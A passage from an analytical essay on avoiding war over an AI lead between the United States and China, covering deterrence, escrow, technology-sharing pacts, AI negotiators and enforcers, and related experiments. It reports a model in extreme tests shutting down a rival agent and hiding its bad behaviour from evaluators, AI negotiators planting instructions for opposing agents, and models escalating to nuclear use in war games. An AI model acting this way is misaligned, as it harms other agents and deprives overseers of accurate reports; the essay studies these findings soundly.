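Scheidel counts both reforms as products of violence. This is hard to dispute for Japan, where American officials took charge only because the country had been defeated in a world war. His argument is weaker for Taiwan. If fear of revolution is enough to make a reform violent, almost any large reform of the twentieth century qualifies, and it is difficult to say what evidence could count against him. A more cautious reading is that force removed the owners' veto, after which the transfer could be orderly and partly paid for. In neither case did owners agree to sell while they still had the power to block the reform.

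### What the numbers can tell about speed

Most of these counts don't record how long the bargaining took. The best figures on time come from Stockholm University's *Nonviolent movements not only win — they win faster*, which describes a study of 381 campaigns between 1945 and 2013. Within a year of starting, 30% of nonviolent campaigns and 9% of violent ones had achieved their aims. Within three years, 51% and 13% had. The 51% is about the same as Chenoweth's overall success rate, which suggests that few nonviolent campaigns win after three years, although the two data sets cover different periods.

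That study measures from the point when people are already organised and protesting. Przeworski's nine elections include the long wait before a government is willing to lose. Britain made its main concessions in eight years, but the American economy had overtaken Britain's two decades before those concessions began. Five years is therefore realistic for the final stage of a transfer, but much less so for the whole process, unless a war, an economic collapse or some other shock has already weakened those who could block it.

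Forecasting from any of these rates is risky because the conditions behind them change. A prediction of how often nonviolent campaigns would succeed after 2010, based on the 1990s, would have been wrong by a factor of about two. Allison's twelve wars all began before any country had nuclear weapons, and neither of his two rivalries since then has led to war between the rivals. This is encouraging and fits Powell's result that very destructive wars are hard to justify. But even if each rivalry still had an even chance of ending in war, both would end peacefully a quarter of the time.

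## Proposed deals between the United States and China over advanced AI

Few countries have pulled far ahead of their rivals economically within a few years, but advanced AI could let one do so. AI systems already help build their successors, so a small lead could grow into a large one. Researchers have suggested several ways to keep such a shift between the United States and China from ending in war.

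### How an AI lead could cause a war

The fear is that the country leading in AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. It might use AI to design new weapons, cripple other countries with cyberattacks or manipulate their politics. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls the worst use of such an advantage "trampling", which means threatening another country's survival.

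Under Powell's condition, a shift in power does not lead to war if the war would destroy at least half of the stakes. This seems to rule out a nuclear war over AI, but the condition assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could win with little damage to itself, so its rival would have nothing left to bargain with.

In a simplified example, two equally strong countries each keep half of the stakes while peace lasts. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning, and the war destroys a fraction d of the stakes. If the country that is falling behind waits instead, its rival has a chance q of trampling it and leaving it with nothing. Waiting is worth (1 − q)/2 and fighting is worth (1 − d)/2, so a patient country fights when q is greater than d. A war that destroyed 60% of the stakes would make sense only if the chance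 of being trampled were above 60%, while sabotage that removed the threat at an expected loss of 5% would make sense at any chance above 5%.

There are good reasons to think q is low. To trample a nuclear power, a country would have to cut the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept. It would need to be sure beforehand that it could find or stop nearly every submarine and mobile launcher. Patell and Guest cite work by Coates concluding that these technical demands make a decisive advantage unlikely, even for the only country with powerful AI.

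But governments act on what they believe. Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by a private company, as a sign of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. In November 2026 President Trump, whose administration calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, said "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). A Chinese official who took that statement literally would set q much higher than Coates does.

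Negotiations could fail because no peaceful arrangement exists that both sides would have reason to keep. For example, one side may be about to outmatch the other, and nothing would bind it to the deal afterwards. Negotiations could also fail because leaders don't find a workable arrangement in time. They might misunderstand the technology, hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair, or reject an unfamiliar scheme that limits their sovereignty. The first problem requires changing what each side can gain by fighting or cheating, while the second mainly requires time, good information and a way for leaders to talk. Most of the proposals try to create an arrangement that would hold, while the diplomacy of 2026 has mostly been about communication.

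### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect countries to keep one another in check by threatening sabotage. A government that saw a rival bidding for dominance could hack the computers training its AI, attack their power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain by making such a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they suggest building data centres away from cities and making the steps of escalation clear in advance.

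In the example above, sabotage gives the threatened country a less destructive option than war. That option may already be partly available. Patell and Guest point to Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies say works for the Chinese state and has broken into American infrastructure.

However, the losses from sabotage are small only if the victim does not escalate. If sabotage carried a one-in-five chance of starting a war that destroyed 60% of the value at stake, the expected loss would be 12% of that value. Sabotage might also achieve little, because a developer can keep a copy of its model elsewhere.

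A bigger weakness is that a saboteur has to decide whether to act before anything has happened, using evidence about software it cannot see, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack. A saboteur that acts on weak evidence may attack an ordinary commercial project, but waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. Iran's case is discouraging because the threat of bombing did not stop it from enriching uranium to 60%, and the bombing itself made the programme harder to monitor.

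Moorhouse (2026), in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, compares mutual sabotage with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Two AI powers could likewise agree that each will leave the other able to disable its AI systems. Moorhouse suspects this would be fragile, because a country might secretly develop the technology it needed to break away from the agreement.

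### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest want the United States to lower q by showing that it would not trample other countries even if it could, mainly to protect itself from a preventive attack. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

Two problems make restraint hard to promise. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty that matters today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that a government's aims can change. Even if American leaders don't want to dominate anyone now, their successors might, or the same leaders might want to once they are able.

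Governments often try to prove their intentions with costly signals, but some sacrifices don't reveal intentions. Suppose the United States would lose 20 in a war, and dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The government can avoid war by giving up 10 now to show goodwill. A restrained government would do so, since losing 10 is better than losing 20. An aggressive one would too, because it would end up with 100 − 10 = 90 instead of losing 20. The sacrifice therefore doesn't show which kind of government made it. Requiring a larger sacrifice doesn't help, because a restrained government would give up at most 20, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 120.

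A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise works better. If the aggressive government would lose more than 100 by trampling a rival, it would hold back, while a restrained government would lose nothing. The usual penalty of this kind is damage to a country's reputation. But a country that dominated the world might not care about its reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China.

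Patell and Guest therefore consider escrow, in which the United States would hand assets to a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. Their best example is AI chips. The United States could keep many of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States reneged. The chips could stay there indefinitely, which matters because an aggressive government could wait to get back a deposit with a fixed return date and then break its promise.

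The right size for the deposit is hard to determine, since one that seems enormous today might matter little to a country whose economy AI has transformed. Patell and Guest suggest depositing prized historical artefacts, because AI cannot make more of them. A country strong enough to overpower its rivals might also take its deposit back by force, although it would have to attack the rival and the holder of the deposit at the same time.

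Foreclosure guarantees would go further by making trampling difficult or impossible. American developers could keep certain dangerous abilities out of their systems, or train the systems to refuse to help with conquest. This would completely reassure a rival that could be sure it had worked. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's files can cheaply train the refusals away. Inspectors would also have to rule out secret systems. A system limited to peaceful science might still invent something useful for war, or help to build a successor without the same limits. A limit that nobody could remove would also be dangerous because it could make a mistake permanent.

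Weapons with narrow built-in limits, such as a missile that disables itself if it enters a particular country's airspace, may be more practical. The missile only has to determine its location, which is much easier than determining whether an enemy has attacked first.

Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An AI-run attack might fall outside that definition because it might involve no soldiers and end within hours. New rules could also alarm a rival by suggesting that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

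Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make believable if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. They think reassurance is more feasible under realistic uncertainty. A rival might put the chance that such an advantage is possible at 50%, the chance that the United States would then get it at 60%, and the chance that it would use it to trample others at 50%. The product, q, is only 15%, which is far too low to justify a war that destroyed 60% of the stakes. But it still exceeds the 12% expected loss from sabotage, so reassurance that prevented open war might not prevent covert attacks.

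### Sharing technology

An agreement that only restrains development leaves the leader's whole advantage in place. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops trying to build the most powerful systems. The paper's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons. About forty countries could build such weapons, but only nine have, partly because nuclear-armed allies protect many of the others.

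In the model, two countries choose in each period whether to do research. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both countries. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and has some chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race, after which the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later period. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

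Money would secure a deal less reliably than shared technology. The laggard could take a single payment and keep racing, and a leader making regular payments would stop once the laggard was too far behind to catch up. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. Each side can also stop after any small step, which was much harder under the Baruch Plan.

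Whether a pact is possible depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one worked example with high stakes, a pact holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning that it would not keep sharing.

This narrow range appears when the everyday benefits of AI are fairly large. If the benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the race, sometimes without receiving any technology in return. If the benefits are very large, both countries race no matter how far apart they are. Higher stakes in the race can make a pact easier, because the leader has more reason to make concessions in exchange for certainty.

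Nobody can count real discoveries this neatly, and Stafford and Trager leave open how negotiators would measure them. In extensions of the model, a pact can survive even if the sides cannot monitor each other perfectly. The more serious limitation is that neither country can attack the other in the model, and the pact lets the leader reach the breakthrough first. If the laggard feared that the leader would then use its advantage against it, it would also need a believable promise of restraint.

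*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous AI advances until development can continue without catastrophic risks. A halt would prevent the shift in power if every country complied. But a country that secretly continued could gain the lead its rivals feared, so this deal depends on verification even more than a sharing pact does.

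### Deals to make before anyone knows the winner

Moorhouse argues that some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Insurance works the same way, since no company will insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened.

In his example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will end up with 10,000 units and the other with 1, and each has an even chance of winning. Both care about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. On that scale, 10,000 units count as 4 and 1 unit counts as 0. The gamble therefore averages 2, the same as having 100 units for certain. If they agreed to split the resources equally, each would get 5,000.

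The same arithmetic shows what happens as one side pulls ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | None |

The leader would accept an even split until its chance of winning reached about 92%. Above that, it would insist on more than half, and once it was certain to win, it would have no reason to share.

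The result depends heavily on both governments disliking risk. If they valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, and they would gain nothing from an even split unless it also prevented a war. A leader who wanted supremacy for its own sake might prefer the gamble.

The deal also faces a familiar commitment problem, because the winner would eventually have to give up 5,000 units to keep its promise. Moorhouse suggests that the two countries could grow in step, so that neither could break away in one move and each could punish small violations. Advanced AI might also help enforce the terms. A more modest deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful within about twenty years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its members did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But an end date would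 give each side a reason to race for a stronger position before the next negotiation.

The main objection to early deals is that people would make lasting decisions when they knew least about what they were giving up. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

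For deals between individuals, Moorhouse suggests limiting how much of their future resources people could sign away, perhaps to 10%, and letting a judge cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what was known at the time. Similar safeguards would be awkward in a deal between great powers, because a deal that is easier to cancel is less reassuring to a country that fears falling behind. An even split between the United States and China would also divide up resources that every other country might have a claim to.

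In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe examined how to write an agreement when the parties cannot foresee future conditions. Exact rules may become meaningless as technology changes, and the parties may abandon terms that no longer match their power. O'Keefe proposed tools from contract law, including broad standards, planned renegotiation and outside arbitrators. These tools help with surprises that neither side wanted, but they do little to restrain a country that understands the terms and is strong enough to ignore them.

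### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have done far less than any of these proposals would require. When their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that official talks on AI lapsed for more than two years after the Geneva meeting.

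Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). That week the presidents agreed to set up an alert system, although Trump had written on the day Xi came to the White House that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

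Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

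The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's foreign ministry said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and they still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

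None of the agreements announced at the three summits adopts deterrence by sabotage, a technology-sharing pact, a halt or a division of future resources. Either government could still prepare for sabotage in secret, since that needs no agreement. The understanding on military AI looks a little like restraint, but it is close to what Patell and Guest call cheap talk, because neither government gave anything up to make it and nobody can check it. The alert channel could be more useful because it could help keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, though it would not stop a country from exploiting a lead.

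The United States is moving away from sharing technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, which China opposed (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The American trade representative had already called such chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they were not part of the September talks (ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*). Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chips. If he is right, American leaders may feel too secure to offer the kind of pact that Stafford and Trager describe.

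Other governments also want a say. Roytburg reports that in July China launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. At the same meeting Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they will also have to decide what to do about their tariff truce.

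## AI systems as negotiators, mediators and enforcers

AI has so far been the subject of the talks between Washington and Beijing, but it could also help conduct them. It could do three jobs, each addressing a different reason why bargains fail. A negotiator searches for terms on behalf of one side, which helps when time is short. A mediator works for both sides and hears what each is hiding from the other, which helps when private information prevents a deal. An enforcer makes the parties' promises believable.

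Researchers have tested AI more as a negotiator than as a mediator or enforcer, but speeding up negotiations might make the least difference. People have often agreed on terms quickly without AI. The Polish Round Table took two months, the Washington naval conference twelve weeks and the treaty on Germany seven months. AI might have helped more with the Iranian agreement of 2015, whose linked limits on centrifuges, uranium and sanctions took twenty months to settle after the interim deal. But that agreement collapsed because nobody could stop an American president from leaving it, and better drafting would not have changed that.

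### A design for automated negotiation

Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle advanced AI, describes a possible process for automated negotiation in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026). Each side first gives its own AI delegate background documents and answers its questions, so that the delegate can model what the side wants and plan a strategy. The delegates then communicate through a neutral AI mediator, which can also question the people they represent. The mediator uses private information from everyone to look for deals that all of them would like, and proposes them without revealing that information. If a delegate is unsure what its side would want on an important point, it goes back and asks. Finally, each delegate brings its side a proposal and explains how hard it would be to get better terms.

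A trusted third party could run the AI mediator. When the stakes are higher, Forethought suggests open code and cryptographic protection, so that the parties don't have to rely on anyone being trustworthy.

Other AI systems would take over once the parties had signed. Two organisations could hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. It would search one organisation's files, ask for anything that seemed missing, and report its conclusions to both, including how good its access had been and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. It would then delete the files. If the parties disagreed about the terms, an AI arbitrator could gather evidence, interview both sides and release or withhold money held in escrow. The losing side could pay for a second review, or pay more for a human one.

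An AI auditor could ease an old problem in arms control, which is that countries fear inspections will help their enemies attack them. Soviet leaders feared that surveyors of their uranium mines would give the United States a list of targets, and Iran says its enemies have used inspections to justify attacks. A machine that confirmed the quantity of uranium without revealing the locations would partly address this fear, though the inspected country would still have to be sure that the machine was not leaking them.

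Forethought accepts that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiations would need. Hughes could press Japan so hard in 1921 because he had read its delegates' instructions, and an AI delegate that knew its government's lowest acceptable terms would be just as tempting to hack. Developers also don't know how to make an AI system reliably serve someone's real interests rather than tell them what they like to hear. Forethought suggests starting with trivial matters such as the office thermostat, and expects diplomats to adopt these tools later than businesses. It warns that confidential bargaining would also help companies fix prices and people plan coups.

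### What a mediator cannot do

The parties would sometimes lie even to a perfectly secure mediator. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem has no complete solution.

Suppose a seller values something at 40 and a buyer values it at 70, and each knows only their own figure. If a mediator asks both for their figures and splits the difference, the price is 55. But a seller who claims 60 raises the price to 65, and the buyer has a similar reason to claim less than 70. If both exaggerate too much, the mediator finds no deal.

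The mediator could instead charge the buyer what the seller says the item is worth, and pay the seller what the buyer says it is worth. Neither side can then improve its own price by lying. But if the item is worth 40 to the seller and 70 to the buyer, the mediator collects 40 and pays out 70. Someone has to supply the missing 30, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies when each side's value could lie anywhere in a range and the ranges overlap, so nobody knows beforehand whether a deal would benefit both. In such cases, no procedure can reach every worthwhile deal while giving both sides a reason to be honest, leaving both free to walk away and using no outside money.

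The loss can be fairly small. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the total gain, because the missed deals are the least valuable.

A cleverer mediator faces the same limit, since the theorem concerns what people have reason to say, which does not depend on the mediator's intelligence. An AI system could get around it only by checking facts for itself. In 1904 Japan could not prove its strength to Russia without revealing its war plan. An auditor that both governments trusted might have studied the plan and told the Russians only that Japan's chances were about even. Resolve is harder to check, because no file shows how much a leader is willing to suffer. Forethought hopes,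 more modestly, that designers can make lying rarely worthwhile, or make it hard to tell when lying would be worthwhile.

War also differs from an ordinary sale because both sides usually know that peace would save something. In Jackson and Morelli's example, once the damage from war to each side exceeds an eighth of the stakes, the same division leaves both sides better off than fighting, whether country A is strong or weak. A mediator can propose that division without any private information. Private information therefore does the most harm when a country expects to lose little by fighting, as it might if it sabotaged a rival's data centres.

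### Experiments with mediators and negotiators

The best-known experiment in AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The participants criticised the winning draft and the system revised it. More than 5,000 people took part. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. However, they only had to agree on the wording of a statement and did not have to give anything up.

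*Robots in the Middle* (Tan et al., 2024) compared language models with people as mediators in fifty invented but more realistic disputes. Judges who did not know who had written each message rated the models' messages as good as or better than the human ones in 84% of cases. Because the disputes were invented, no one had to live with the outcome here either.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a tournament in which people from many countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then carried out more than 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better overall, while domineering ones were good at claiming a larger share of the available value. Some tactics, such as planting instructions in a message for the opposing agent to follow, exploited weaknesses specific to AI.

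In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods on behalf of employees. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees, gave each $100 to spend, and had its Claude model interview them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent for each person then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

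Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two, it secretly gave each person an even chance of having a weaker model bargain for them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in each case about an eighth of the average price. It sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold it to the same buyer for $38. People rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one market and the stronger one in another, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect.

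The hidden disadvantage would matter far more in a transfer of power. If the side losing power had the weaker AI, it might give up more than it had to and discover this only years later, when it could no longer do anything about it. If it suspected this beforehand, it might refuse to delegate the negotiation to AI at all.

In other ways the office market is a poor guide to such transfers. Selling a bicycle did not weaken anyone's position in the next negotiation, and the employer had promised that the goods would change hands, so a commitment problem could hardly arise. Anyone who got no acceptable offer kept their things.

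### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how AI models behave when the imagined stakes are as high as possible. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced its intended action. It then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

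Eight of the options available to the models were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Three times a model reached all-out nuclear war, although in two of these cases it had chosen a less extreme action that the game's built-in accidents escalated.

In some games, one side was a rising power and the other a declining one. In all of these, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted, as the theory of preventive war predicts. But the prompt had encouraged this with a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

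Deadlines seemed to change the models' behaviour dramatically.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

These figures leave out games in which a model played against itself. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents could safely push it back. With a deadline, it sometimes held back for most of a game and then attacked. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and launched a large nuclear strike on turn 19, when Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

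The lack of concessions is less alarming than it sounds, because Payne's game had, in effect, no bargaining range. Whichever side acted more aggressively gained territory at the other's expense, and the models could not sign a treaty, split the territory or call in a third party. The game therefore cannot show whether the models would have found a deal if one had been possible.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide information about language models, not about human crises. They think the models escalate partly because strategists have written much more about threats than about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and models learn from those public statements. This is a good objection to using the games to predict what presidents will do, but it is much weaker if a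 president is considering delegating to a model, because then the model's own behavior is what matters.

The most useful result for that purpose is how much GPT-5.2's behavior changed under pressure. Negotiators usually reach the hardest part of a bargain just before a deadline. A delegate that had behaved well for months in small trades, or even in the early rounds of the same talks, might behave differently as the deadline approached.

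### Handing the weapons to an enforcer

None of these experiments tested an enforcer. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that third-party "treaty bots" could enforce an agreement between two countries, or that each country could build the treaty's limits into its automated forces in a way the other could verify.

*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative essay of July 2026, goes much further and proposes that rival powers hand their weapons to AI systems that follow agreed rules indefinitely. It credits this idea to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Escrow only penalizes a country for breaking its promise, whereas a country that no longer controlled its weapons could not use them to break it. A declining side would then have no reason to start a preventive war.

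The enforcer would also solve the problem of stakes that cannot be divided. Two sides with incompatible aims could hold a lottery weighted by their strength, and the enforcer would make the loser accept the result. This would answer Powell's objection that the loser might refuse. The essay makes an exception for enemies who see each other's losses as good in themselves, since there may be no deal that both prefer to fighting.

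The paper predicts that the process would start with small agreements. Once some of these worked, each side would prefer to settle the rest for good rather than leave its position open to challenge, and a permanent settlement could follow very quickly. This assumes that AI systems can construct such a deal and that people will trust those systems.

### Can AI systems construct the deal?

AI systems could reassure one another in ways that people cannot. According to *Freeing Thucydides*, they could inspect each other's internal files, keep those files in joint custody, or train a new system together to act as the enforcer. The essay concedes that a model's files do not reveal how it will behave, that one side could secretly corrupt the new system, and that every method of verification must itself be verified.

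It replies that the parties need enough verification, not perfect verification. In an invented example, a deal is safe only if five things are true: the inspected model is the one actually running, the hardware can be trusted, the sensors work, nobody has corrupted the training, and the auditor is reliable. If each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five are true only 77% of the time. A leader who saw a 40% chance of national ruin without a deal might accept a 23% risk that the enforcer would fail, but one who put the chance of ruin at 5% would be foolish to do so. The argument is therefore strongest for governments that greatly fear ruin without a deal, which are also the ones most tempted to attack.

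A bigger difficulty is that the enforcer, before it has any power, cannot protect whichever side hands over its weapons first. The Baruch Plan and many civil war settlements ran into the same problem. Small simultaneous steps would help less here, since a country could hand over its military software and keep a copy. The essay explains well why a completed settlement might last, but says much less about how rivals would get through the transition.

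### Would leaders trust them, and should they?

The essay argues that leaders will naturally come to trust AI systems. By the time such a deal is possible, AI will already run much of the army and the economy, and the systems a leader relies on every day will explain why the deal is better than the alternative. The leader also doesn't have to trust these systems completely if the alternative is to be hopelessly outgunned within months.

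Recent evidence suggests that AI systems would be good at this kind of explaining. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This makes leaders more likely to agree to such a deal, but it doesn't make their decision more likely to be right, because the same system could probably persuade them to accept a bad settlement. A leader who knew this would have reason to discount the advice, and opponents at home would say that a machine had talked the government into surrender.

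The evidence on whether leaders should trust such systems is discouraging. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims their makers did not intend. METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. That reason would not apply to a more capable model put in charge of weapons.

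Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August. One reason, according to ITmedia's Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, was how its Mythos 5 model behaved in deliberately extreme tests. When several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. It also sometimes hid its own bad behaviour from evaluators. These tests do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but an AI enforcer would most need to be reliable in extreme situations.

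METR's review also shows how much a reviewer's conclusions depend on what the reviewer can see. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival government would probably be shown less than METR was, although it would want to see more.

Both sides would also have to trust any AI that enforces an agreement between them. An American president might come to rely on American systems, and a Chinese president on Chinese ones, but each would know that the other had helped to build the common enforcer.

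### Speed, and what a permanent settlement would freeze

AI also makes the problem harder. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes METR's estimate that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Military power need not grow at the same rate, but if its growth did accelerate, the effect could be large. In the earlier calculation based on Powell's assumptions, shortening one rise in power from two years to one was enough to turn a peaceful bargain into a war. A faster negotiator would not change that result, because both sides in the calculation already know all the terms.

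Human decision-making does not speed up when events do. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought the Americans would have taken far greater risks if they had had only a day to decide.

*Freeing Thucydides* accepts that faster change worsens commitment problems, but argues that higher stakes also put more pressure on everyone to negotiate. A reader objected that the same pressure could lead to war, and that the essay needed to explain why AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the danger. The objection is strong because a government can use a more capable model for weapons research as soon as it works, while an AI enforcer first needs a track record that the government's enemies also trust. The essay acknowledges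 that one country may win a decisive advantage while the others are still building that trust.

According to the essay, if the enforcer did work, it would protect whatever distribution of power existed when the parties signed. If the AI systems were loyal to the leaders of the major powers personally, those leaders could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such an agreement could last even if both sides came to regret it. An end date would prevent that, but it would reopen the contest later.

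Some past bargains turned out better because nobody could enforce them fully. An incorruptible enforcer of Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 would have held many freed people to their apprenticeships until 1840, two years longer than they served.

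## Replacing slow institutions: Nepal, Albania and the risk of coups

AI delegates might one day draft a settlement in an afternoon, but a cabinet, parliament or court would still have to approve it, which often takes months. If violence breaks out because these bodies are too slow, a faster alternative might prevent it. Two countries seemed to be trying this in September 2025, though their older institutions kept more of the power than the headlines suggested. Young Nepalis voted for a prime minister on a chat app, and Albania's government gave a computer program the title of minister.

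### Nepal's five days

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, banned more than two dozen social media apps, including Facebook and YouTube. Discord, a chat platform used mainly by video gamers, was not blocked in the first round, according to Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord*. Young people who were already angry about corruption and unemployment used Discord to organise a protest for 8 September.

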